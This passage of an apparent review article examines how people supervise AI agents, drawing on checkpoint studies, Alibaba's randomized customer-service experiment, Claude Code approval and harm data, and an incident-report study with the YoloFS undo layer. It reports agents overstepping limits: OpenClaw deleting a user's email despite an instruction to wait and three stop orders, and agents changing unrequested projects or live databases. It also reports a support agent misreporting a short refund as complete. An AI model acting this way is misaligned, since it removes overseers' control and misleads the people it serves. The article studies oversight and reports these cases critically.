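The method uses the probability that the agent will get each step right and the time it takes to check a result, inspect a step and redo a step. It works backwards from the end of the task. At each step, it calculates the expected remaining time if the next check came one step later, two steps later and so on, and keeps the option with the shortest time.

Suppose an agent takes 16 steps of ten seconds each and makes one mistake, equally likely at any step. If the user checks only at the end, the agent has to redo an average of 8.5 steps, which takes 85 seconds. An additional check after step 8 cuts this to 45 seconds. But if only one task in ten contains a mistake, the check saves an average of four seconds of repeated work, which is probably less than the check itself takes.

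Zhou and colleagues then had 48 people supervise a simulated agent that shopped online, edited images and played a cooking game. People finished a task in an average of 228.9 seconds with checks at the calculated points, 13.5% less than the 264.7 seconds they took when they checked only at the end. The additional checks shortened the task by about 29% when the mistake came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but lengthened it by 4.5% when the mistake came late. Each check also took 38% less time, because people had fewer steps to think about. Thirty-nine of the 48 participants preferred the additional checks to a single check at the end.

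The researchers chose the checks for a simulated agent that would complete only about one task in three without an error, and six of each person's seven trials contained an error. A more reliable agent would need fewer checks and gain less from them.

The agent's own work took about 78% of the total time, so much of the saving came from the agent repeating less work. This doesn't show that the additional checks reduced interruption load, because participants had no other work to do while they waited. Someone who had turned to another job would lose time whenever the agent called them back, as Bailey and Konstan's participants did when interrupted. For that person, fewer checks could be better even if the agent took longer to finish.

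The calculation also assumes that people always notice a mistake when they check, but participants in the earlier trials with real agents failed to identify an error in 5 of 40 cases. It also assumes that the agent can correct a mistake by redoing the step, which isn't true of a payment the shop can't recover. A person therefore has to check a large refund before the money leaves, however reliable the agent is. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future work examine compulsory checks for high-stakes actions.

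### Agreeing on a plan first

A person can also help prevent mistakes by discussing the plan before the agent starts. *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 48 participants used four strategies to supervise agents that operate a computer, working on live websites. The strategies differed in how people delegated the work and how closely they stayed involved.

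Agents took fewer problematic actions under the plan-based strategies, but people were not correspondingly better at stopping such actions once they became visible. No strategy was best on every measure of people's opinions. The clearest differences were in how much people trusted the agent, which depended on the context.

Participants' accounts suggest that whether they stepped in depended partly on whether they could recognise that a risky moment needed their judgment. Keeping people more involved doesn't guarantee that they will recognise it. Anthropic's testers were involved throughout, but the dangerous command reached them in the same kind of prompt as the routine ones. For the refund, the manager could approve a plan in which the agent gets the call log checked before it proposes any payment. The agent would then have no reason to ask her for 4,000 dollars before the phone call was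 confirmed.

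## Field data from customer service and coding agents

Companies that run agents at scale can record what people do when real customers, pay and deadlines are involved. Most of these records count approvals, interruptions and questions but don't show which decisions were right. They also rarely compare similar groups of people, because people choose how to supervise an agent. Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company, avoided this problem by randomly choosing which customer-service workers would supervise an agent.

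### How the Alibaba experiment worked

*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analyses this experiment, which covered 647 workers and 680,676 chats on Alibaba's Taobao marketplace in August 2024. Nobody had the agent in the first two weeks of the month. From 15 to 31 August, Alibaba assigned 302 workers to supervise it and left the other 345 to work as before. The researchers compared the change in each group's results between the two periods.

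The workers were remote freelancers who usually had about three chats open at once. The agent handled only standardised problems, which made up 5.8% of all chats. It identified the problem, questioned the customer and followed Alibaba's standard procedures to propose a solution. A worker remained responsible for each of these chats and could watch it while answering other customers.

A handover could start in three ways. One monitoring program looked for requests beyond the agent's abilities, for example when a customer changed the subject. Another looked for signs of frustration or doubt. A worker could also take over unprompted. Whoever took over had to finish the chat. In one example from the paper, a customer had paid 653 for a product but was refunded only 598, and the agent replied that the refund had gone through without any problem. A worker took over, found a service fee that the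 refund hadn't covered and arranged to return it.

The researchers measured how long each chat lasted, whether the customer contacted Taobao again about the same problem within seven days, and how the customer rated the service from one to five. Customers rated only 17% of chats, though this share was similar in both groups. None of these is quite a measure of decision quality, because a worker who correctly refuses a refund may get one star and a second message from the same customer.

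### Faster chats and lower ratings

The table shows the changes that the random assignment supports.

| Change caused by the agent | Chats suitable for the agent | Other chats | All chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | −15.5% | −1.8% | −3.1% |
| Repeat contacts | +2.3 points (could be chance) | +0.2 points (could be chance) | +0.3 points (could be chance) |
| Rating | −0.41 | +0.09 | +0.06 (could be chance) |

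The paper estimates durations on a logarithmic scale and reports the results as percentages without converting them. The table gives the correctly converted percentages, which differ little from the paper's here but a lot for some later figures.

Customers got faster service but liked it less in the chats that suited the agent. Wang, Zhu and colleagues conclude that the agent had limited effects on repeat contacts, but the 95% interval ranges from a fall of 0.6 points to a rise of 5.2 points. When they grouped the data by hour instead of by day, they found a statistically significant rise of 2.5 points. A small increase in unsolved problems therefore seems more likely than none.

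The fall does not show in the average rating for all chats because so few chats suited the agent. If the effects in the table stayed the same, the overall average would start to drop once the agent handled more than about 18% of chats. This figure is only a rough guide because the benefit to the other chats might also grow as the agent took on more work.

### Better service in the chats the agent never touched

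That benefit is surprising because a second task usually made the first one harder in the interruption experiments, but here the agent also did some of the work. Workers supervising the agent switched away from each of their other chats slightly less often and spent six fewer seconds away from it, out of roughly 200 seconds. They had as many chats open as before, so the researchers conclude that the agent freed some of their attention.

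The random assignment makes the improvement credible, but not necessarily that explanation. Alibaba paid workers by volume for chats that suited the agent, but for other chats it multiplied their pay by a bonus based on service quality. A worker supervising the agent therefore had a financial reason to give the other chats more attention. Both explanations could be true, and a company that used the same arrangement but paid workers differently might not see the same gain.

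### Technical, emotional and worker-initiated handovers

A person took over about 65% of the agent's chats. To compare the types of handover, the researchers paired each of 11,069 agent chats with one that a worker in the other group had handled alone. The paired chats involved similar problems, customers and workers, and the customers sounded about equally upset and urgent in their first messages.

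| How the agent's chat went | Share | Duration | Repeat contacts | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical handover | 44% | +21% | +0.4 points (could be chance) | −0.01 (could be chance) |
| Emotional handover | 9% | +50% | +6.0 points | −0.93 |
| Worker-initiated handover | 12% | +10% | −3.2 points (could be chance) | −0.52 |
| No handover | 35% | −48% | −0.6 points (could be chance) | −0.86 |

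Converting the results from logarithms changes the figures more in this table. The paper reports a time saving of 64.6% in chats without a handover, but the correct figure after conversion is about 48%.

After a technical handover, customers were about as satisfied as those who had dealt with a person throughout, although the chat took longer. After an emotional handover, customers waited much longer, came back more often and gave much lower ratings. Worker-initiated handovers received ratings between those of the other two types and added the least time.

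These comparisons are weaker than the randomized one because Alibaba didn't randomly choose which customers would become frustrated. The pairs match only on how the chats began, and the type of handover depends on what happened afterwards. Some customers who lost patience with the agent would have lost patience with a person too, so the table probably exaggerates the harm in emotional handovers. Workers may also have chosen to take over chats they thought they could fix.

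The same bias should raise ratings for the chats with no handover, since neither program raised an alert in them and no worker saw a reason to step in. Those ratings still fell by 0.86. Weighted by the number of chats, the changes in the table add up to a fall of 0.45, close to the 0.41 in the randomized comparison. About two thirds of that fall came from chats without a handover. Repeat contacts in these chats barely changed, so the researchers suggest that customers disliked how the agent communicated. Some customers may instead have given up, which would also leave no repeat contact.

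### Taking over late

Emotional handovers tended to happen late in a chat, after frustration had built up. Judging from the published averages, the agent and customer had exchanged about seven rounds of messages by then, compared with three or four before other kinds of handover.

Workers also put less effort into emotional handovers. They sent an average of 8.9 messages after these and about 10 after other handovers. A language model graded their messages and judged them proactive, for example in following up unprompted, in 44% of emotional handovers and about 57% of the rest. They also sought less information and offered less complete solutions, but showed as much empathy. Wang, Zhu and colleagues attribute the reduced effort to learned helplessness, the tendency to stop trying when effort seems useless.

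Sending 10% fewer messages seems too small a change to explain a drop of nearly one rating point. There could be fewer messages because an angry customer left sooner, or because the long exchange with the agent had already established the facts. The researchers also treat the worker's smaller share of the conversation as a sign of low effort, but anyone who takes over late will have a smaller share regardless of effort.

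The researchers recommend earlier intervention, and the better results of worker-initiated handovers support this. But customers take time to become frustrated, so the effects of a late handover and an emotional one are hard to distinguish in these data. A company could test whether earlier handovers help by making the frustration monitor more sensitive in randomly chosen chats, though this would also send workers more customers who would have been satisfied without them. Earlier intervention would probably help in the refund case. If the agent tells the customer three times that her claim is late before it calls the returns manager, the manager has to deal with an angry customer as well as an unconfirmed phone call.

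The experiment didn't vary what a worker received at a handover, so it can't show whether a summary or supporting evidence would have helped. The agent also dates from 2024, and a current model would probably need to hand over fewer of these chats.

### What a 97% approval rate can show

Coding agents can make far more requests than Alibaba's agent did. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains that, by default, Claude Code used to ask before every file write and shell command. In its August 2026 announcement, Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts and interprets this as a sign that many approve by reflex.

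Like the 93% that Anthropic reported earlier, this rate can't show how carefully people review commands unless we also know how many commands were bad. If 5% were bad, users approved at least two in five of those, but if 1% were bad, users could have caught them all. Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers is much better evidence of careless approval because the researchers knew which command was dangerous.

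The 97% also leaves out actions that people have allowed in advance. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a standing rule that allowed some shell commands. Anthropic adds that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% have rules nearly as broad, such as permission to run any Python script. It is unclear whether these are percentages of all users or only of those with rules. If they cover all users, nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote a very broad one, but if they cover only those with rules, about a quarter of users have such a broad rule.

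A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission prompts switched off. About 62% of users have either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command, but these are very different choices to combine in one figure. Sessions without prompts may still be protected by Anthropic's sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a command can reach but takes more effort to set up.

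People mostly write standing rules for commands they would approve anyway, so removing the rules would probably push the approval rate above 97%. If the rules also cover some dangerous commands, more bad actions would run without any change in the approval rate.

### Why people reject more plans than commands

Claude Code can also research a task and present a plan before it edits anything. Users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of single actions. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people examine plans more closely. If so, that would be a strong reason to replace many small requests with one large one.

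People may well have more attention to spare for plans, which they see far less often than permission prompts. A plan also gives them more to judge, because it describes in ordinary language what the agent intends to do, while a prompt may show a single command whose purpose isn't obvious. The stakes are higher too, since approving a poor plan can waste an hour of work, while most single commands do little harm.

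But plans could also be wrong more often simply because each contains many choices. If a user would object to 3% of individual steps, and a plan contains 16 independent steps, the user would object to something in 39% of plans. Real steps aren't independent and plans vary in length, but the calculation shows that the gap could arise even if users examine the steps in a plan no more carefully than individual steps.

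A rejection also means something different in each case. According to Anthropic's *permission modes*, a user of the current version who doesn't accept a plan can choose "No, keep planning" and say what to change, which is an ordinary step in agreeing on the work. A 39% rejection rate is 64 rejections for every 100 approvals, so users could reject plans at this rate and still eventually approve every one after a few revisions. Approving a plan lets the agent start editing, and one of the approval options switches to automatic review, so users have good reason to settle any disagreement first.

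Evidence from outside Anthropic suggests that users may reject Claude Code's plans simply because they disagree with them. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions with coding agents from developers who had agreed to publish their logs. About 69% of the data came from Claude Code. Developers corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure in 45.7% of turns, about as often as Claude Code users reject its plans. Single-command prompts are the exception, perhaps because there is little in one command to disagree with.

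The two groups of users differ, so this comparison is only suggestive. A direct test would put the same mistake in a plan for some people and in a separate prompt for others. Chen and colleagues found that plan-based supervision didn't make people better at stopping problematic actions, which is a reason for caution.

### Harm under manual and automatic review

Anthropic also compared harm in real sessions with manual approval and with the automated reviewer. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, only from accounts that had agreed to share data. A model then graded how severe any harm was and how clearly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated reviewer.

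Both percentages cover only flagged sessions, so the difference could reverse across all sessions if the safety systems flagged the two kinds at different rates. Anthropic doesn't publish those rates, but suppose the systems flagged 1,000 of every 100,000 manual sessions and 3,000 of every 100,000 automatically reviewed ones, perhaps because the automatically reviewed sessions ran longer. Serious harm would then occur in 63 manual sessions and 72 automatically reviewed ones per 100,000.

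Users also chose their own mode, partly based on the task. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an Anthropic article about customers, describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who uses automatic review for most work but checks each action himself when the agent works on live infrastructure. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, switches back to manual approval when the agent reviews colleagues' code on his behalf. If many people do this, manual sessions will contain more of the work where mistakes are serious, however well people review it.

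Other differences could favour manual approval. Longer sessions give an agent more chances to do harm, and people might trust the automated reviewer with more ambitious tasks. A session with manual approval can also include commands that nobody reviewed because a broad standing rule let them through, so the 6.3% doesn't measure how often a person approved something harmful. The same self-selection affects Anthropic's report that, at companies that adopted automatic review, people who use it complete about 25% more code changes.

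Randomly assigning new users to a starting mode would largely solve these problems, since many people keep the default. Until a company publishes such a comparison, the harm figures modestly suggest that automatic review is at least no worse than manual approval as people actually use it, but they don't show that automatic review prevents more than half of serious harm.

### How often people interrupt and agents ask

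People can also supervise an agent by letting it work and stepping in when something looks wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) studied this in Claude Code before automatic review was a default. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without any approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more, in about 9% of turns (a turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops), compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

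Anthropic sees this as a shift from approving each action to monitoring the work. That fits the data, but people who turn off prompts have to interrupt if they want to object. Experienced users may also set harder tasks, and those who reach 750 sessions aren't a random sample of those who started. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion*, a newsletter article, reasonably treats these changes as more informative than the approval rate. Still, more frequent interruptions don't show that people interrupt at the right moments.

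The agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks, it also stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic used Claude to classify the reasons in a sample of 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns:

| Why the agent stopped | Share | Why a person interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
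| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague request | 13% | The person had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To obtain missing credentials or access | 12% | The person wanted to take the next step | 7% |
| To get approval | 11% | The requirements had changed | 5% |

Only about one stop in nine was an approval request, the kind of stop that most research on human approval covers. Clarification questions were much more common. In the largest group of human interruptions, the person had to supply something the agent lacked, so the agent may have needed to ask in some of these cases. The group also includes corrections of plain mistakes, and an agent that doesn't know it is wrong has no reason to ask.

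Baumann and colleagues report that agents rarely stop to ask for clarification. This finding and Anthropic's can both be right, though they seem to conflict. Developers in the Baumann data interrupted only 4.5% of turns, so an agent could ask more often than that and still ask rarely. The logs also show a notable amount of correction after the agent had finished a turn, when it had already done the work.

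Correcting an agent's code later isn't reliable protection either. Developers kept about 70% of the agent's code in sessions where it wrote nearly all the code they saved to the project, compared with 63% in sessions where both contributed. Yet an automatic security check found about 3.2 times as many new vulnerabilities per line in the sessions where the agent wrote nearly everything. The projects may have differed in other ways, but the higher acceptance rate didn't mean the code was safer.

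The figures on questions may already be out of date. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's automatic review mode also encourages the agent to keep working without asking clarifying questions. Vorwerck reports that the agent now works nine times as long between interruptions as under the previous default. Most of that increase probably comes from fewer permission prompts, but some may come from questions the agent no longer asks. A person would notice the fewer interruptions immediately but discover a wrong guess only later.

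Anthropic's February study also covers agents that other companies built on its models. It classified only 0.8% of nearly a million actions as irreversible (sending an email to a customer, for example). If that is roughly right, an agent that asked only before irreversible actions would ask roughly 8 times per 1,000 actions. People were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. Both figures are upper limits because the classifier sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none.

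### How many agents one person runs

Even infrequent questions can add up when one person supervises several agents. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) measured how many agents people ran at once in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. They counted agents as simultaneous if their turns overlapped for more than 30 seconds, and recorded each person's highest number in one week of June 2026.

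| Users | Never ran two at once |
|---|---|
| Personal accounts | 63.9% |
| Business accounts | 67.4% |
| OpenAI's own staff | 10.7% |

Most outside users who ran agents in parallel ran at most two at once. More than 10% of all users ran three or more at some point in a week, while 28.6% of OpenAI's staff ran five or more. The queueing problem that Wang, Liu and Wang analysed, in which several agents wait for one manager, is therefore still uncommon outside companies like OpenAI.

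Johnston and colleagues stress that OpenAI isn't typical. Its staff have no usage limits, know the models well and share methods with each other, so their usage shows what might happen elsewhere under the same conditions. Even there, the median employee's agents ran for a total of 2.5 hours a day. At the 99th percentile, the total was about 71 hours, equivalent to three agents running day and night. If each agent asked one question per hour of work, a rate invented here for illustration, an employee at the 99th percentile would receive about 71 questions a day.

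The study doesn't count questions or approvals, so it can't show the interruption load. It also excludes gaps of more than 30 minutes from an agent's working time, because many of them occur while the agent waits for a person. Data on those gaps would be valuable because it could show how long a question goes unanswered when someone supervises five agents instead of one.

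## Interviews, surveys and incident reports

Usage logs show that a developer approved a command but not why. To learn the reasons, researchers have interviewed people, asked them to respond to hypothetical requests and collected public reports of agents doing damage. These sources depend on what people remember, expect or choose to publish, so they are more useful for understanding why people make bad decisions than for estimating how often they do.

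### What developers consider before approving

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115. Eight of the 115 had never noticed an agent asking for permission, so only the other 107 answered the questions about permissions.

| Request or situation | Response | Share of 107 |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only access | More likely to allow | 98% |
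| Isolated environment | More likely to allow | 82% |
| Clearly limited access | More likely to allow | 81% |
| Deleting files | Less likely to allow | 69% |
| Action that doesn't fit the task | Less likely to allow | 67% |
| Access to sensitive data | Would never allow | 62% |
| Access to email or other personal information | Would never allow | 59% |
| Administrator rights | Would never allow | 56% |

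Respondents cared about the scope and risk of an action, but also about whether it matched what they had asked for. Permissions often can't express what a user asked for. One interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project. The agent also changed other projects, which its permissions allowed but the user didn't want.

Reversibility also mattered, although the evidence comes mainly from the interviews. One person relied on backups and Git, which keeps earlier versions of code, and preferred to do any justified deletion personally. Salerno and colleagues suggest that a permission prompt should state whether the user can undo the action and how.

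Refusals can be as ambiguous as approvals. The same interviewee refused several requests from a coding agent, which then stopped asking but kept working. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the agent's new method respected the refusals. Salerno and colleagues therefore want people to be able to reject either a single action or a whole approach. For example, if the returns manager refuses to pay 4,000 dollars for the espresso machine, the refusal needs to make clear whether the agent may offer the customer store credit instead.

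### How attention changes with practice

About 48% of respondents said they read permission requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved them by default. They could choose more than one answer. A third of them had become less careful over time, and 42% sometimes skipped the agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information. One interviewee worried about permissions at first, but said the requests kept looking alike and "after that, I stopped caring". Another, who had three hours to deliver some work, reported reading nothing and testing the result afterwards.

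People said they saved their attention for requests that looked risky. About 77% looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64% at unexpected ones. This works only if dangerous requests look risky, and the dangerous request in Hossain and colleagues' experiment, to send report.csv, did not.

Their monitoring followed a similar pattern. About 70% watched an agent more closely when the task was important or risky, and 32% watched less closely once it had performed reliably. Many combined several methods: 69% interrupted or redirected the agent as it worked, 52% checked the finished result, and 40% sometimes let it run with little monitoring.

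People are probably less careful than these answers suggest. In the same survey, 70% said they paid close attention to permissions, so at least 22% said this but did not say they read requests carefully. Yan's participants also approved actions they had marked "never", so what people say they would never allow is a poor predictor of what they approve. The survey's respondents were volunteers recruited mainly through professional contacts and social media, so people with strong views on permissions may be overrepresented.

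### Predicting the answer instead of asking

If people answer consistently, software could learn their preferences and ask less often. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested this by having people respond to short imagined situations, or vignettes. They recruited 205 people in the United States and excluded two for invalid responses. Each person trained an imaginary assistant by answering 20 questions about sharing data with tools such as a travel-booking service. A question could cover several types of data, and for each type the person chose to always share, share once, refuse once or always refuse.

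People's choices varied widely with the subject of the request and the type of data. They chose "always share" for 56% of the data in entertainment requests but 22% in finance. They were more cautious about passport details and social security numbers than about meeting details. Older participants chose "always share" less often, while people who knew more about AI and used it more chose it more often. Men and women differed little.

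In a quarter of the questions, the assistant also asked for data that the task didn't need. Earlier in the study, participants had picked out the data they thought each task required, so Wu and colleagues could compare their judgement with their permissions:

| Did the task need the data? | Participant thought it was needed | Participant thought it wasn't |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Shared 89% of the time | Shared 67% |
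| No | Shared 78% | Shared 38% |

Participants who misunderstood the task shared unnecessary data about twice as often as those who understood it. The participants had already seen a warning that the assistant might request too much data, so a general warning does not replace telling people why a tool needs each piece of data.

To predict the decisions, the researchers gave a language model each participant's earlier answers, age group and attitudes to AI and privacy. They added suggestions from a second model, which looked for participants with similar answers. The combination predicted 85.1% of decisions correctly. Measured against participants' own answers, its unsafe approval rate was 15%, meaning it would have shared 15% of the data they wanted to withhold.

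That accuracy is less impressive than it looks, because people allowed sharing in 69% of the decisions used for testing, so a program that always shared would have been right that often. Without a person's earlier answers, the combined model was right only 66.9% of the time, although it would have withheld most of the data that people wanted to keep private. Answers about one to four earlier tasks raised its accuracy to 77.7%.

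The test also covered only "always" and "never" answers, so it doesn't show whether a model can recognise when someone wants to be asked. In more than half of their answers, participants decided for one occasion and told the assistant to ask again, much as Yan's participants mostly chose "ask" for their standing rules. The model was right 94.4% of the time on the quarter of test decisions where it was most confident, but an assistant that acted only on those predictions would still have to ask about the other three quarters.

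Wu and colleagues measured how well predictions matched what people said about an imaginary assistant, not whether people's decisions were wise. Even perfect predictions would repeat people's mistakes, as would a standing rule based on past approvals.

### Reports of damaged files

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* analyses 290 public reports about agents and files from February 2024 to March 2026. Most came from GitHub, where developers report faults in software. Of the 290 reports, 158 described confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated an attack, and 83 described a weakness that nobody had shown to cause harm.

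Problems with user review contributed to the incidents in 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without approval, and in 31 the prompt didn't show what the command would do; at least six involved both problems. Better-worded prompts could have helped in the 31 cases, but not where the user had switched prompts off.

The researchers conclude that too many uninformative prompts drive people to allow everything. This is plausible, and Salerno and colleagues' interviewees describe the same pressure, but some people would probably switch off even a few good prompts. We can't tell from the reports which people were worn down by bad prompts and which would have switched off any prompts.

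The incident reports also can't show how dangerous it is to switch prompts off. About 28% of them involved automatic approval, but nobody knows what share of all agent sessions did. The 28% figure would suggest a large extra risk if only 5% of sessions used automatic approval, but none if 28% did. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start without prompts, but this doesn't settle the question because it covers one product and a different period. People are also more likely to report a wiped drive than a file they restored in a minute.

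### The deleted inbox

In 56 of the reports, the agent failed to follow an explicit instruction. It ignored the instruction in 38 of them. In 28, the instruction had dropped out of the text the model was working from, which can happen during compaction, when software shortens a long conversation to make room for more.

In February 2026, an agent called OpenClaw deleted email belonging to Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta, without her approval. She had asked it to suggest what to archive or delete from her inbox and added "don't action until I tell you to". According to her posts, which Willison (2026) reproduced with a description of her screenshot, Yue told it to stop three times in about two minutes while it kept issuing commands. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer where it was working. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw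 AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that it deleted hundreds of emails.

Yue said the agent had worked well on a small test inbox. By her own diagnosis, her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, which removed her instruction. Ahmed (2026) reports in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’* that she called it a "rookie mistake". If she is right, the test couldn't have revealed the problem, because the instruction disappeared only when the job was large. The third of survey respondents who relax after an agent has performed reliably could make the same mistake when they give it a bigger job.

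Yan uses the incident to distinguish an instruction from an enforced boundary. An instruction to ask is text that the model has to retain and follow. An enforced pause, such as when a developer marks a tool as needing approval, is part of the software around the model and works even if the model loses the instruction. Here, it would have produced a request for approval instead of a deletion. Yue's orders to stop had the same weakness as her original instruction because they were also messages to the agent, whereas a dependable stop button has to halt the program itself.

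The pause also has to cover every way the agent can take the action. Yue's agent reached her mail through typed commands, so a rule that paused only a tool named "delete email" might not have stopped it. In 77 of the 290 file reports, restrictions on an agent's built-in tools didn't apply to the commands it could run. Giving the agent permission to read mail but not delete it would have blocked every way of deleting it. If Yue had wanted the agent to delete mail once she approved, one request listing the messages would have been easier to review than hundreds of separate prompts.

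### Undoing changes instead of approving them

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* proposes another way to ask less often, by letting the agent change files freely but making the changes visible and reversible. The researchers built YoloFS, a layer of software between the agent and the computer's files. YoloFS records the agent's edits and deletions in a holding area and leaves the original files unchanged. After each command, it shows the agent which files changed and saves a snapshot, so the agent can return to an earlier state. At the end, the user reviews the remaining changes and applies or discards them.

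Undoing an agent's actions can't help once it has read a password, so YoloFS pauses when the agent tries to open a protected file. It names the file and asks the user whether to allow access. The user can also set a rule for next time. If nobody answers within a time limit, YoloFS refuses access. The agent can't approve its own request or change the rules.

The researchers first tested YoloFS on 11 tasks in which a routine command did hidden damage, such as a formatting tool that also deleted documentation. Without YoloFS, Claude Code failed to prevent the damage in 10 tasks and asked the user in the other. With YoloFS, it noticed and undid the damage in eight. In the remaining three, it accepted the damage as normal, for example when a script for publishing a program deleted the source code. YoloFS still held those changes so that the user could reject them.

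No users took part, so the test can't show whether a person would have rejected the unwanted changes. The projects contained only 10 to 41 lines of code, which makes an unwanted deletion easy to spot, whereas a long session could change hundreds of files. Someone who approves commands by reflex may well apply the final changes by reflex too.

The second test used 112 simple file tasks. A script approved every permission request and, where possible, chose not to be asked again. Claude Code averaged 0.9 requests per task without YoloFS and 0.4 with it, and completed nearly all the tasks either way. OpenAI's Codex averaged 0.4 even without YoloFS, because it can change files inside a project without asking. YoloFS would therefore save Codex users few prompts, but it would let them undo those changes.

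These counts leave out the final review. If a person reviewed the changes after every task, YoloFS would need 1.4 interventions per task, more than Claude Code alone. YoloFS reduces the interruption load only if one review covers many commands, as it would in a long session.

Holding changes for review could have helped with most of the reported harm. Among the 207 incidents and demonstrated attacks, 44% involved writing to files, including overwriting them, and 39% involved deleting files. The other 17% were leaks of secrets, which nobody can reverse. YoloFS also protects only files on the user's computer, so it wouldn't have held deletions from an online mailbox for review.

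The same idea could work for a refund if the shop delayed the payment until the next morning. The agent could prepare the 4,000-dollar refund immediately, and the manager could check the day's refunds together and cancel this one without a separate interruption. But if the shop's software sends every payment she hasn't cancelled, refunds will go out unchecked whenever she is too busy to look.
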